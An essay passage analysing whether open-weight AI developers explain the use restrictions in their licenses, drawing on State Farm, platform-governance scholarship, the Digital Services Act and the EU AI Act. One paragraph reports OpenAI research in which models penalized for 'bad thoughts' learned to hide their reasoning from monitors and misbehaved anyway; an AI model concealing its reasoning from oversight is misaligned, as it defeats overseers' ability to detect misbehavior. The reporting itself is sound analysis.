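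Muse Glimmer is likely to pass its behavior on in turn, since Meta's list of intended uses includes generating training data for other models and judging their outputs. Llama 4's naming rule mostly helped Meta's publicity, but it also gave people some information about where such a model came from. Without that rule, a fine-tuner can train a housing model on Muse Glimmer's answers and give it any name, and the association may never learn that Meta influenced how its help page treats tenants.

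## Do the published documents give reasons for their rules?

Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba rarely explain their rules in the documents that contain them. At most they hint at a rule's purpose, without offering evidence, discussing alternatives or answering objections. They sometimes give better reasons in launch posts or to journalists, where someone reading the rule is unlikely to see them.

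The table applies the four tests from *State Farm* to six rules. Three come from Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), one from Mistral's usage policy, and one from the license DeepSeek used until the end of 2024. The sixth is from Alibaba, which released its open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 but in 2026 brought back a commercial condition for its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, reports the terms in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (roughly, "Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026). A company needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates earn more than $50 million a year and it either sells access to the model or builds an "AI Work Assistant" on it, meaning mainly a coding or office product.

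| Rule | Words nearest to a reason | Purpose? | Facts? | Alternatives? | Objections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4: no military uses | "a risk of death or bodily harm" | Yes, for a whole group of rules | No | No | No |
| Llama 4: no multimodal license for people and companies based in the EU | None | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 4: disclose known dangers to end users | "safely and responsibly" | Only for the policy as a whole | No | No | No |
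| Mistral: no unqualified professional advice | "without proper qualification" | Implied | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, 2023 license: no fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights | "an individual's legal rights" | Implied | No | No | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max: separate agreement for some large companies | None reported | No | No | No | No |

A developer doesn't need to justify every rule in its use policy. Meta's ban on terrorism needs no explanation, and where a rule only repeats the law, lawmakers have usually given reasons already. Reasons matter more when a developer forbids something legal, or when people can't tell how far a rule extends.

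### Why the purpose of a rule matters

Meta's ban on military uses is the best explained of the six. It appears in a list of activities that could kill or injure people, along with guns, illegal drugs and heavy machinery. The risk of injury or death is a good enough reason to ban targeting software, but a poor one to ban everything the rule covers, which includes "nuclear industries or applications". A nuclear power station that used Llama to organize its maintenance records would apparently break the rule, even though good maintenance records prevent injuries.

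Meta doesn't argue in the policy that only a complete ban is workable, though it could make a serious case for this on the grounds that it can't see what a power station or an army does with a downloaded model. The rule also refers to American arms-export regulations, so part of its purpose may be to keep Meta out of legal trouble.

The duty to disclose known dangers has an obvious purpose, but Meta doesn't explain why it covers only known dangers. A housing association that never tests its chatbot on notice periods won't know that the chatbot gets them wrong and so has nothing to disclose, while one that tests and finds the errors has to warn its tenants. The rule is therefore more demanding for careful deployers than for careless ones. Meta could also have required testing, which it recommends in the Muse Glimmer card.

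Mistral's policy doesn't explain the purpose of its rule on professional advice, so the association can't tell which precaution it needs. If Mistral is worried about wrong answers, the association could have a housing lawyer check a set of standard replies and let the model use those. If Mistral is worried about people practicing law without a license, the lawyer might need to supervise individual conversations.

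DeepSeek's rule on automated decisions is clearly meant to protect people's legal rights, and the license's preamble adds a general concern about misuse. But DeepSeek doesn't explain why involving a person would help. A clerk who approves every ranking in the repair queue without reading it might satisfy the rule but leave the neighbor's leak unrepaired.

Alibaba apparently gives no reason for the Qwen condition, but Huxiu supplies one. The license uses two of Alibaba's own products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples of an AI work assistant, and it exempts specialized products such as translation tools and online shopping. Huxiu concludes that Alibaba doesn't want another company to build a rival to Qoder on Alibaba's best weights without paying. That seems right, but it's a journalist's inference, and in *State Farm* the Court wouldn't let even industry lawyers supply reasons that the agency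 hadn't given.

The purpose is also harder to infer from Alibaba's next license. On August 26, 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental preview of its next generation of models, on terms without the $50 million threshold. A three-person startup can build a coding assistant on the flagship without Alibaba's permission but needs it to sell one built on the preview.

### Reasons published somewhere else

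Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains the Llama restrictions in general terms, as a way "to help ensure that the models are used responsibly". The four questions it answers about the EU exclusion all concern who may use the models, not why the exclusion exists.

In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its coming multimodal model in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. This statement doesn't identify a law or the part of the model that might break it. It also doesn't explain why an American company may sell a product containing the model to EU customers while a Dutch company may not build one. Neither the policy nor the FAQ gives even this reason, so a Dutch developer would have to find it in old news stories.

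Technical reports can show where a rule's subject came from. Klyman notes that Meta's report on Llama 2 listed the risks that safety training was meant to reduce, including crime, hateful content, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. The list closely matches the use policy in Llama 2's license, so Meta seems to have used much the same risks to write rules for people and to train the model. A tenant seeking legal advice could be affected by both, because the association is nervous about the policy and because the model was trained to be cautious. But a list of risks doesn't explain why a particular risk calls for a ban instead of a warning.

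DeepSeek gave a better reason for dropping its restrictions than it had given for imposing them. In a few lines of its Chinese-language announcement of R1 in January 2025, it explained that it had written its own license to suit large models, but was switching to the MIT License because experience had shown that nonstandard licenses could be harder for developers to understand. It didn't mention the people whom the old restrictions might have protected.

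DeepSeek may have a commercial reason for staying with the MIT license. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, quoted by Huxiu, its founder Liang Wenfeng said that outside companies couldn't run DeepSeek's models as cheaply as DeepSeek does. If so, DeepSeek has less need than Alibaba for a license condition that keeps rival hosts away. On August 13, 2026, DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights under MIT and announced that its peak price for generated text would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The increase gives other hosts more room to compete, so Liang's argument may be weaker now.

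Mistral gives a clear reason only for a choice about model behavior, not for a use restriction. It didn't tune its earlier open models for safety because it wanted to let users refine moderation for themselves. This is a real argument, but Mistral doesn't address the obvious objection that many deployers lack the staff to do this.

Some developers publish no use restrictions and don't explain why. Klyman suggests that a developer may intend the model only for research, think it too weak to be dangerous, or expect the companies that adapt it to write their own rules. It may also have rushed the release and left the documents unfinished. Readers can't tell from a bare MIT license which reason applies.

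Developers explain why a model is safe to release much more fully than they explain their rules for using it. Meta says that Muse Glimmer doesn't count as "Frontier AI" under its internal risk framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, but that it assessed the model's risks as a precaution. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta said the much larger Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in that framework. This kind of evidence can justify publishing the weights, but it doesn't explain why a hosting company's revenue should determine whether it may use them.

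### MiniMax explains an exclusion

The Chinese developer MiniMax excludes the EU, the UK, South Korea and the United States from the license for the weights of H3, its video generation model. Its *Q&A About License* explains the exclusion in a few paragraphs, under a question that wrongly describes the license as "limited to" those four places.

MiniMax wants to avoid releasing the weights where the law on AI video is unsettled. It points out that enforcement of the EU's AI Act has begun while the practical requirements for video and people's likenesses are still changing, and that it is involved in a US copyright case about AI video. Huxiu reports that Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, tied the American exclusion to a lawsuit by Hollywood studios. The reasons for excluding Europe and South Korea are vaguer. MiniMax doesn't name any provision that the weights might violate.

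MiniMax also explains why people in the excluded places can still use H3 through its online service. It can filter content, protect minors and act against copyright infringement on its own servers, but not on someone else's computer.

MiniMax says it had two options: wait until every jurisdiction had clear rules, or release the weights now with some territories excluded. It chose the second and describes the exclusion as "not yet" rather than "not ever". It had other options, such as excluding only the United States, where it was being sued, but it does at least compare its choice with one alternative.

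The objections came from users on Hugging Face, and the replies were uneven. One user asked why the application form for a special license was on an outside website, and was told it would soon move to MiniMax's own domain. Another asked what a hobbyist would have to demonstrate to get a license, and Lee replied that anyone who applies "will auto get access". That seems to conflict with the Q&A, in which MiniMax promises to review each planned deployment and confirm that it has suitable safeguards. If approval is automatic, the form lets MiniMax record applicants' promises but not check them. A third user observed that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading the model, so only companies are likely to comply.

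Someone who read the license could find these reasons without much trouble. In the Hugging Face discussion *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, Shinku asked how the American exclusion was supposed to work. Another user posted a link to the Q&A, which MiniMax keeps in the same repository as the weights. Shinku replied that the link explained everything and closed the discussion.

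MiniMax's explanation is far from perfect, but it passes the first test and partly passes the other three. The company had a strong incentive to write it, since it had promoted H3 as an open release and then excluded many of the developers it was courting. Meta's exclusion of EU licensees is a very similar rule, and Meta could have published a similar explanation with the Llama weights.

### Where did Muse Glimmer's policy link lead?

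In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta writes that its usage policy "can be found here [link]". The bracketed word links to a file called USAGE_POLICY.md in Meta's own Muse Glimmer repository on Hugging Face, though in plain text it looks like a placeholder that somebody forgot to fill in. Interfaze, a company that sells a competing model, has a copy of the card with the links intact.

OsaurusAI's *Muse Glimmer 30B JANG 6M* is a compressed version of the model for Apple computers, and OsaurusAI lists the usage policy among the files it copied from a specific revision of Meta's repository. So Meta did write a policy, store it with the weights and link to it from the card. Neither Interfaze nor OsaurusAI quotes the policy, so their pages don't show whether Meta gave any reasons in it.

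Anyone who downloads Meta's whole repository gets the policy along with the model, which makes it much easier to find than Alibaba's separate policy for Qwen. People who get the model elsewhere depend on whoever shares it to include the file. OsaurusAI includes it and tells its users that both the policy and Apache 2.0 apply, although Apache 2.0 does not require them to follow the policy.

### What OpenAI carries over to gpt-oss

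OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that explains many of its rules for how its models should behave. In August 2025 it also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0. In their usage policy, which is only a few lines long, OpenAI mainly asks users to obey the law. It leaves as much to deployers in this respect as DeepSeek does.

The difference is in how the models' default behavior is explained. OpenAI said in its launch post that it had trained both gpt-oss models with the aim of aligning them with the Model Spec, so a deployer can look there for the rule behind a default and may find a reason for it. In the first version, from May 2024, for example, OpenAI wanted its models to give information on legal subjects without giving regulated legal advice, and to recommend a professional where appropriate. If the housing association used gpt-oss and a tenant asked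 why the assistant kept sending her to an adviser, the association could consult the Model Spec, but it had no such document for Tarn.

The connection is fairly loose. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for the models in its own products and has revised it several times, and a model meant to follow the document may not succeed. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reported that both models did worse than its hosted model o4-mini at following the *instruction hierarchy*, the principle that a system prompt outranks conflicting requests from users. This matters to an association that relies on its system prompt to keep tenants' data private.

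The card also gives a much fuller reason for one training decision than accompanies any of the six rules in the table. Both models write out a *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. OpenAI considered training this reasoning like any other output, but it wanted developers to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehavior, so it chose not to train it directly to look safe. It cited its own research, in which models penalized for "bad thoughts" learned to hide them and misbehaved anyway. It also acknowledged that the raw reasoning may contain false statements or language that its safety policies would not allow, and advised developers to filter or summarize the reasoning before showing it to users.

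A deployer can disagree with that choice but can see why OpenAI made it and what work it creates. OpenAI also warned that deployers might need to add safeguards to match the protections in its own products, and that once the weights were released, attackers could retrain them to remove refusals and OpenAI could not withdraw them. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content according to a policy the deployer writes. The association could use one to enforce a rule about legal advice, but it would have to write the rule and any reasons for it.

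### Do developers give reasons when they enforce a rule?

A developer might not explain a rule but still explain its decision to a user it punishes. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by Stanford researchers in 2023, scored ten leading developers on how much they disclosed. Klyman reports that all ten published what their users could and couldn't do, three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

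A company could meet this low standard by telling a suspended user which rule they had broken, without explaining the rule. The finding also matters less for downloaded weights than for hosted models, whose users can lose access. If the host in Tarn's story cut off the housing association, the association would need to know what had gone wrong before it could fix it.

The index's 2025 edition covered Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024, though the researchers also changed the questions and the set of companies. The score combines many subjects, from training data to computing power, so the fall doesn't show whether developers became worse at explaining their enforcement decisions.

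## Can terms of service serve as a justification at all?

A developer's terms can contain a justification, but people's acceptance of the terms isn't one. If Northmere explains its ban on the unlicensed practice of law, anyone can judge the explanation, including people who never clicked "I agree". However many people accept the terms, their acceptance can't replace a missing explanation. The same is true of licenses, acceptable use policies and the terms of service for hosted products, because in each case a company writes the conditions and other people accept them.

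### Why terms make poor reasons

Terms of service can tell people what to do and settle who is liable if something goes wrong without explaining the reasons for the rules. Klyman found that more than 40 of the 127 banned uses in developers' policies concern content that may be illegal, and concludes that developers want to reduce their liability for it. Open-weight developers banned slightly more uses on average than developers that keep their weights private (24.5 compared with 20), even though they are less able to enforce the bans. Klyman's possible explanations include that shared licenses contain long lists and that developers give up little by adding a ban nobody can enforce. If the second explanation is even partly right, a long list is poor evidence that the developer thought about each rule.

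A rule can protect the company and still be a good rule. But while protection from lawsuits gives Northmere a reason to adopt the rule, the tenant with the broken boiler has no particular reason to care about that protection.

Terms also apply to the people who accept them, who are often not the people affected. The tenant and her neighbor never accepted any terms from Northmere. Klyman describes a harder case, in which the user is the person at risk. A ban on generating self-harm content makes sense for someone who wants to spread it, but it also covers a distressed person who turns to a chatbot for help and is in no position to police its answers.

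Use policies also don't cover how the model behaves, so they can't explain its behavior. For example, Klyman points out that many developers train their models to be polite but don't forbid users to generate rude text.

The company that drafts the terms can usually change them without anyone else's agreement. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted "military and warfare" from the uses its policy banned. In a post that April, Klyman noted that several of the 30 policies had changed significantly while he was writing about them. A company that drops a use restriction doesn't have to explain why, unlike the agency in *State Farm*, which had to explain why it was repealing its rule. This problem is smaller for downloaded weights. Someone who received a model under the MIT license can keep using it on those terms whatever the developer publishes next.

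#### What does a click consent to?

In *Boilerplate* (2013), the American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argues in detail against treating standard terms as agreements. As traditionally understood, a contract involves two people who bargain and each willingly give something up. Radin argues that for mass-market terms, the requirement has weakened from consent to assent, then to notice, and finally to notice that the law only presumes someone received. She also sees harm to democracy, because a company whose terms cover millions of people can cancel rights that legislatures gave them. She would judge standard terms by the importance of the right at stake, the quality of the consent, and the number of people who lose the right.

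By that measure, Llama's indemnity and limits on liability are more troubling than its ban on terrorism, which takes away nothing anyone was entitled to. Some parties in the chain also consent more fully than others. A software firm whose lawyer reads the Llama license before anyone downloads the model has given fairly full consent, and Klyman notes that corporate users can sometimes negotiate looser terms, an option individuals don't have.

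Even supporters of use restrictions accept part of this criticism. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) concede in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that the kind of license they propose gives people no direct way to say "no" and still benefit from the model.

Even if the software firm had read and discussed every line of Northmere's terms, its agreement would justify holding the firm to them but would not justify anything to the tenant.

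### Do developers govern like platforms?

Social media companies also write rules for people who have little say in them. In *Digital constitutionalism*, Suzor (2016) proposes judging platforms by the values of the rule of law. Under these values, governance should be consensual, transparent, equally applied, relatively stable, fairly enforced, and respectful of human rights. Suzor argues that these values are foreign to contract law, which is the basis of the relationship between platforms and users. In a related paper, *The responsibilities of platforms*, Suzor reviewed the terms of fifteen of the largest English-language platforms and found that all gave the owners broad, unfettered discretion.

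The Llama 4 terms would get a mixed result on this test:

| Suzor's value | Llama 4 license and use policy |
|---|---|
| Consensual | The firm that downloads the model accepts the terms, but affected persons don't |
| Transparent | The rules are public, but some exceptions appear elsewhere or depend on a private request |
| Equal and stable | Meta grants exceptions case by case, and the license text is fixed but the policy's web page can change |
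| Fairly enforced | Meta can terminate the license for any breach, and the license provides no appeal |
| Respects human rights | The policy forbids discrimination but gives a person harmed by it no claim |

The comparison with platforms is limited because a platform can delete a post or close an account, while Meta can't see what a software firm does with a downloaded copy of its model. Meta therefore has less power over each user of its model than Instagram has over each of its users, and arguably owes less explanation for how it uses that power. But Meta also trained the behavior that the firm starts with, which gives it considerable power of another kind that Suzor's test for terms wasn't designed to assess.

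In *Lawless*, Suzor traces legitimacy to the consent of the governed, meaning a common acceptance that those in power have the right to govern. This requires much more than clicking to accept terms. Klyman similarly complains that AI developers write their policies without input from users or outside partners. Anthropic has tried a more participatory approach, surveying Americans about how language models should behave and using the responses to train a model. The survey concerned the model's behavior, which is closer to what the tenant would want a say in than a list of banned uses.

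### Licenses that state their purposes

A contract can include reasons for its terms. Many contracts begin with *recitals*, which are statements of background and purpose. Recitals usually create no duties, but a court may use them to interpret an unclear term.

BigScience (2022) explains its reasoning in the preamble to its license for BLOOM, a large multilingual language model. It cites concerns ranging from racial discrimination to the treatment of sensitive information, and presents the license as a balance between openness and responsible use. BigScience had licensed the resources used to develop BLOOM under Apache 2.0, and says it changed the conditions for the model itself to promote responsible use. It also says that the restrictions draw on an ethical charter the project had adopted, and that "some" are based on the model's limits as described in BLOOM's model cards.

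This is more than Meta or DeepSeek offered, but BigScience doesn't identify which restrictions came from the model cards. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* reproduces all 13 forbidden uses, including "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", and none has its own reason.

BigScience's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives two possible grounds for its restrictions: BLOOM's technical limitations, or ethical and legal concerns. The difference matters to a fine-tuner. If BigScience banned medical advice because BLOOM gets medicine wrong, a company that retrained the model and tested it thoroughly could argue that the reason no longer applied. That argument would fail if BigScience thinks that no language model should advise patients. An account of BLOOM's release on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website adds scientific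 evidence, participants' opinions and the draft EU AI Act as sources for the restrictions, but it doesn't match them to particular rules either.

BigScience invited objections to its license in a public discussion, yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher working on linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, raised a serious concern about the rule that people must disclose when text is machine-generated. Labeling the text would make the messages harder to hide. BigScience could have drafted an exception more easily if it had recorded the rule's purpose, since a rule meant to stop fake reviews, for example, doesn't need to cover laboratory experiments.

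#### From a model's limits to a rule

Contractor and colleagues show how a developer could base license restrictions on facts about a model. They took published fact sheets for five small models and wrote a license clause for each. One was a weather model that predicted very poorly outside the northeastern United States, where its training data came from. Its clause forbids using it to forecast weather outside that region.

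Another model, which captioned images, performed badly in low light and always produced a caption, even for objects absent from its training data. Contractor and colleagues reasoned that a wrong description could endanger a blind person's life, so their clause forbids using the model to identify things for visually impaired people. They offer the clauses as illustrations and don't necessarily endorse them. This one would be easy to challenge, because a blind person might prefer an unreliable caption of a family photograph to none, and the evidence about low light would equally support a warning or a ban limited to navigation aids.

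Readers can make that argument because the paper contains the reasoning, which the license wouldn't include. The clause about visually impaired people states a prohibition without giving a reason, and the complete sample license at the end of the paper has no recitals.

Two of the sample clauses answer one of the objections to terms, since they cover people other than the licensee. One requires the licensee to tell an end user when the technology affected a decision about them. The other lets the licensor notify everyone affected if the licensee breaks the rules. If Northmere had used the first clause, the housing association might have had to tell a tenant that Tarn had ranked her repair, but her neighbor might not count as an end user. The second clause allows the licensor to notify people but doesn't require it, and Northmere wouldn't know who they were.

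### Could developers share reasons as well as rules?

Few open-weight developers have the staff to write a careful explanation for every rule. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, interviewed four AI researchers and developers who had released projects under responsible AI licenses. One said that licensing was "not our expertise". Another had avoided modifying a license because users would struggle to tell the versions apart.

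McDuff and colleagues also sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types. Almost all the licenses had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, while far fewer restricted military uses. Nearly every clause prohibited something, though some had exceptions. To avoid confusion, they recommend "standardized customization", in which developers start from a common set of restrictions and add others for their field. They designed a license generator with menus for these choices and icons showing which subjects the restrictions cover.

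Standard clauses would make rules easier to recognize, and a well-written explanation could be reused with each clause. But an explanation that relies on test results is harder to reuse for another model. McDuff and colleagues describe a generator that lets a developer add a restriction by ticking a box, without providing evidence that the model needs it. They acknowledge that a standard set of clauses involves value judgments about which behaviors are riskier.

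BigScience adapted its BLOOM license for general use with no critical modifications, according to RAIL, the initiative that promotes responsible AI licenses. Developers could then apply almost the same restrictions to other language models and to image generators, including any restrictions that BigScience had based on BLOOM's own limitations. Klyman warns that developers who reuse policies this way are less likely to consider each provision carefully. By January 2024, 41,700 model repositories on Hugging Face had licenses of this family, according to McDuff and colleagues.

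### When is a use restriction defensible?

Chae and colleagues, summarizing Klyman, give four conditions for a defensible restriction on conduct. It must be clear, predictable and proportionate, and there must be a strong consensus in society that the conduct is illegitimate. Klyman's examples show why proportionality matters. Several policies ban content about illegal drugs, and these bans apply both to dealers and to social services that help people who use drugs do so more safely.

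The consensus condition is harder to accept. The law usually already forbids conduct that nearly everyone agrees is wrong, so a developer's ban adds little. Developers most need to explain their restrictions on conduct people disagree about, such as political campaigning or military work, yet the condition would rule out those restrictions however good the explanation was. It makes more sense if it applies only to restrictions that developers give no reasons for.

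Defenders of unrestricted open source would reject most of these rules even if they came with good reasons. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, compares a program to a pen in *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them* (2012). He argues that people may write horrible things with a pen, but its maker shouldn't have the power to control what they write. On this view, a thoughtful explanation from Meta doesn't settle whether Meta should make the decision.

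Use restrictions also face practical objections. Contractor and colleagues recall the license for JSON, a common data format, which requires that people use the software "for Good, not Evil". Most people can convince themselves that they aren't doing evil, so the rule gives little guidance, but it still breaks the accepted definition of open source. Use restrictions also conflict with licenses such as version 3 of the GPL, which forbids anyone who passes on the software from adding new restrictions. Klyman observes that open weights without use restrictions let more people take part in deciding what is acceptable, because each downstream developer can choose a policy and adapt the model to it.

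These are good arguments against controlling users through a license, but Meta still owes its users an explanation of what it trained Muse Glimmer to do, even if it leaves them entirely free. Unlike a pen, the model has habits of its own. It refuses some requests and asks for confirmation before some actions, even though it has an Apache 2.0 license.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

A legislature can make a company give reasons when it applies its own terms, as the EU has done with its Digital Services Act. The Act has applied in full since February 2024. It covers *intermediary services*, such as social networks and web hosts, which carry or store information that other people provide.

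Article 14 requires these services to explain in clear language how they restrict the content users provide, and to tell users about significant changes to their terms. The services must apply and enforce the restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and consider everyone's rights and interests, including users' fundamental rights such as freedom of expression.

Article 17 applies to services that store users' information. When such a service removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must generally give the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

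- what the service restricted, and for how long where relevant;
- the facts it relied on, and whether it used automated tools;
- the law or term involved, and why the content was incompatible with it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

These duties address several complaints about terms by ensuring that users learn about changes, get an explanation addressed to them, and can dispute it. But Article 17 mainly requires a service to explain why a post broke a rule, not why the rule exists. If a site bans all medical advice and removes a nurse's post about mold, it can comply by quoting the ban and identifying the advice. Article 14 does more to constrain the rule itself, since a very broad ban may be hard to apply proportionately.

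Neither duty applies to downloaded weights as such. Once the software firm has copied Llama to its own computers, Meta isn't storing or carrying the firm's information, so it isn't providing an intermediary service. Nor does a ban in a license remove anything the firm has posted. Meta must therefore give reasons to an Instagram user in Rotterdam when it deletes her post for breaking its terms, but it doesn't have to give reasons to a Dutch developer it excludes from the Llama 4 license.

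Hugging Face, by contrast, stores and distributes models that users upload, so it probably counts as a hosting service. If it took down the software firm's version of Tarn for breaking the site's rules, it would have to tell the firm why. The tenant would get no explanation, because she hadn't uploaded anything. A housing association that rewrites its chatbot's answers isn't moderating her content either.

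Model developers have no comparable duty, so whether they explain their enforcement decisions depends on company policy. Klyman reports that in 2024 only seven of 14 developers disclosed whether they justify these decisions to users, and eight disclosed whether users can appeal.

### Rewriting a Llama rule

Meta's policies for Llama 2 and Llama 4 forbid using the models for the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Klyman objects that the Llama 2 policy doesn't define heavy machinery, and that a robotics company might break the rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot.

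Suppose the housing association hires a roofing firm that wants to use Llama 4 in a similar way, to let workers control a hoist by voice. The table shows a rewritten version of the part of the rule that covers machinery. All the test results are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Rule | Do not let Llama 4 control a machine that could seriously injure someone, unless a separate safety system can stop the machine. |
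| Purpose | To protect people nearby from wrong commands. |
| Evidence | Meta tested 2,000 spoken instructions on a simulated building site. Llama 4 issued 60 wrong commands, and nine of them moved a load over a person. |
| Rejected alternative | Meta considered having an operator approve every command. In a trial, operators approved 41 of the 60 wrong ones. |
| Reply to an objection | Researchers warned that a complete ban would block work on safer robots. The rule therefore allows simulations and machines with a separate safety system. |

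This version passes all four tests from *State Farm*. The roofing firm can tell whether the rule covers its hoist, and it can dispute the evidence if, for example, its workers use only five fixed commands. The rewrite also changed the rule, because evidence about dangerous commands supports a safety requirement but not a ban on operating every heavy machine. Having to state a reason would have given Meta cause to narrow the ban.

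It would also have created a legal risk for Meta, because a person injured by a hoist could cite the 60 wrong commands as proof that Meta knew of the danger. A company that writes terms mainly to limit its liability has an incentive to leave such evidence out, even when it would make the rule more convincing.

| Problem with terms | After the rewrite |
|---|---|
| They command without explaining | Solved for this rule |
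| They shift liability | Remains: the firm must still cover claims against Meta over its use of the model |
| They address only those who accept them | Partly solved: anyone can read the reason, but a tenant hit by a falling tile gains no right under the license |
| They cover conduct, not the model's behavior | Remains |
| The drafter can change them alone | Partly solved: readers could ask what had happened to the evidence, but Meta wouldn't have to answer |
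| Acceptance is weak consent | Remains, though the rule now depends less on consent |

Consent matters less because the test results support the rule for everyone, including people who never saw the license. The firm's agreement to the license no longer has to justify the rule, but it still gives Meta a basis for holding the firm to that rule.

The rewritten rule still doesn't specify how the model should behave. If a worker on the roof shouts "bring it over" while two people stand below, Llama 4 might move the load, ask where to put it, or refuse until the area is clear. The rule would permit all three as long as the hoist had a separate safety system.

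## What does the law require developers and deployers to explain?

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States require some developers to describe their models and disclose serious risks. They also require some deployers to explain individual decisions, though most of these requirements have not yet taken effect. None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reasons for a model's behavior.

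These duties would require very different documents in the tenant's story. Northmere would *disclose a risk* by reporting that Tarn could help someone make a weapon. It would *describe the model* by listing what Tarn can do, how Northmere trained it and which use policy applies. The housing association would *explain a decision* by telling the neighbor what part Tarn's ranking played in delaying his repair. Somebody would have to *justify a behavior rule* by saying why Tarn sends tenants to an adviser.

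### What must a model's provider document in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a model, meaning the organization that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based anywhere and give the model away for free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its weights to someone else's repository is still the provider.

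The duties for *general-purpose AI models* have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, so the category includes nearly all well-known open-weight language models.

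A provider must prepare two sets of documents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can ask to see the first. The provider must offer the second, without being asked, to companies that build the model into their own products. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this second set covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, technical requirements and training data.

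The provider therefore must record any use policy that applies, but it doesn't have to adopt a policy or explain the one it has. Northmere could comply by copying out its one-line ban on the unlicensed practice of law.

The rules on documents for the AI Office come closer to requiring reasons. Annex XI of the Act requires the provider to document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what it designed the model to optimize. If Northmere rewarded Tarn for recommending advisers, the AI Office could argue that this was a key design choice and ask for the rationale. But Northmere might read the phrase more narrowly, as covering technical matters such as the model's size and training method. In either case, neither the tenant nor the software firm would have a right to see the answer.

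The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the July 2026 amendments to the Act didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models. However, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that reached the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1. Muse Glimmer was released a year after that cutoff, so the later deadline doesn't apply to it.

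#### Can a developer avoid the duties by excluding the EU?

A developer that supplies a model to other companies can avoid being treated as its provider under EU law, but only if it unequivocally rules out distribution and use in the EU, including inside other companies' products. Suppose an American company builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU. If the developer had not ruled this out, the European Commission would still treat it as the model's provider. If it had, the American company would become the provider.

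Meta's EU exclusion for Llama 4 probably isn't complete enough to keep the model off the EU market, because it lets EU customers use products that contain the model. MiniMax excludes the EU from its license for the H3 weights but offers the same model there through its online service, which also counts as putting it on the EU market.

### Which licenses qualify for the open-source exemption?

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing either set of documents. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

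The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research and growth, and that publishing the weights, the architecture and information about usage already makes a model transparent. The second reason is more convincing for a model's structure than for its behavior. Anyone with a copy of Tarn can discover that it recommends advisers, but can't discover why by inspecting the weights.

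To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish information about the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it into a system. A good model card could cover all of this without listing any use restrictions. The exemption therefore removes the duty to document acceptable use policies for many of the models that third parties can most easily modify.

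The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can contest this with the Commission. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. Providers of models with systemic risk must produce both sets of documents whatever the license, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

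The license matters as well. The table summarizes how the Commission's guidelines treat common terms.

| License term | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Credit the developer and keep its notices | Allowed |
| Share modified versions on the same or comparable terms | Allowed |
| Research or noncommercial use only | Defeats it |
| No redistribution | Defeats it |
| Extra license above a certain number of users | Defeats it |
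| Separate commercial license for particular uses | Defeats it |
| Payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale | Defeats it |
| Ban on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Allowed if proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria |

#### Apache 2.0 and a revenue condition

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license passes easily, so Meta's exemption depends mainly on how much computing power it used. For many language models, the Commission approximates training compute as

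C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. By this formula, a model with 30 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only after about 56 trillion tokens. The longest training run among the guidelines' own worked examples used 36 trillion.

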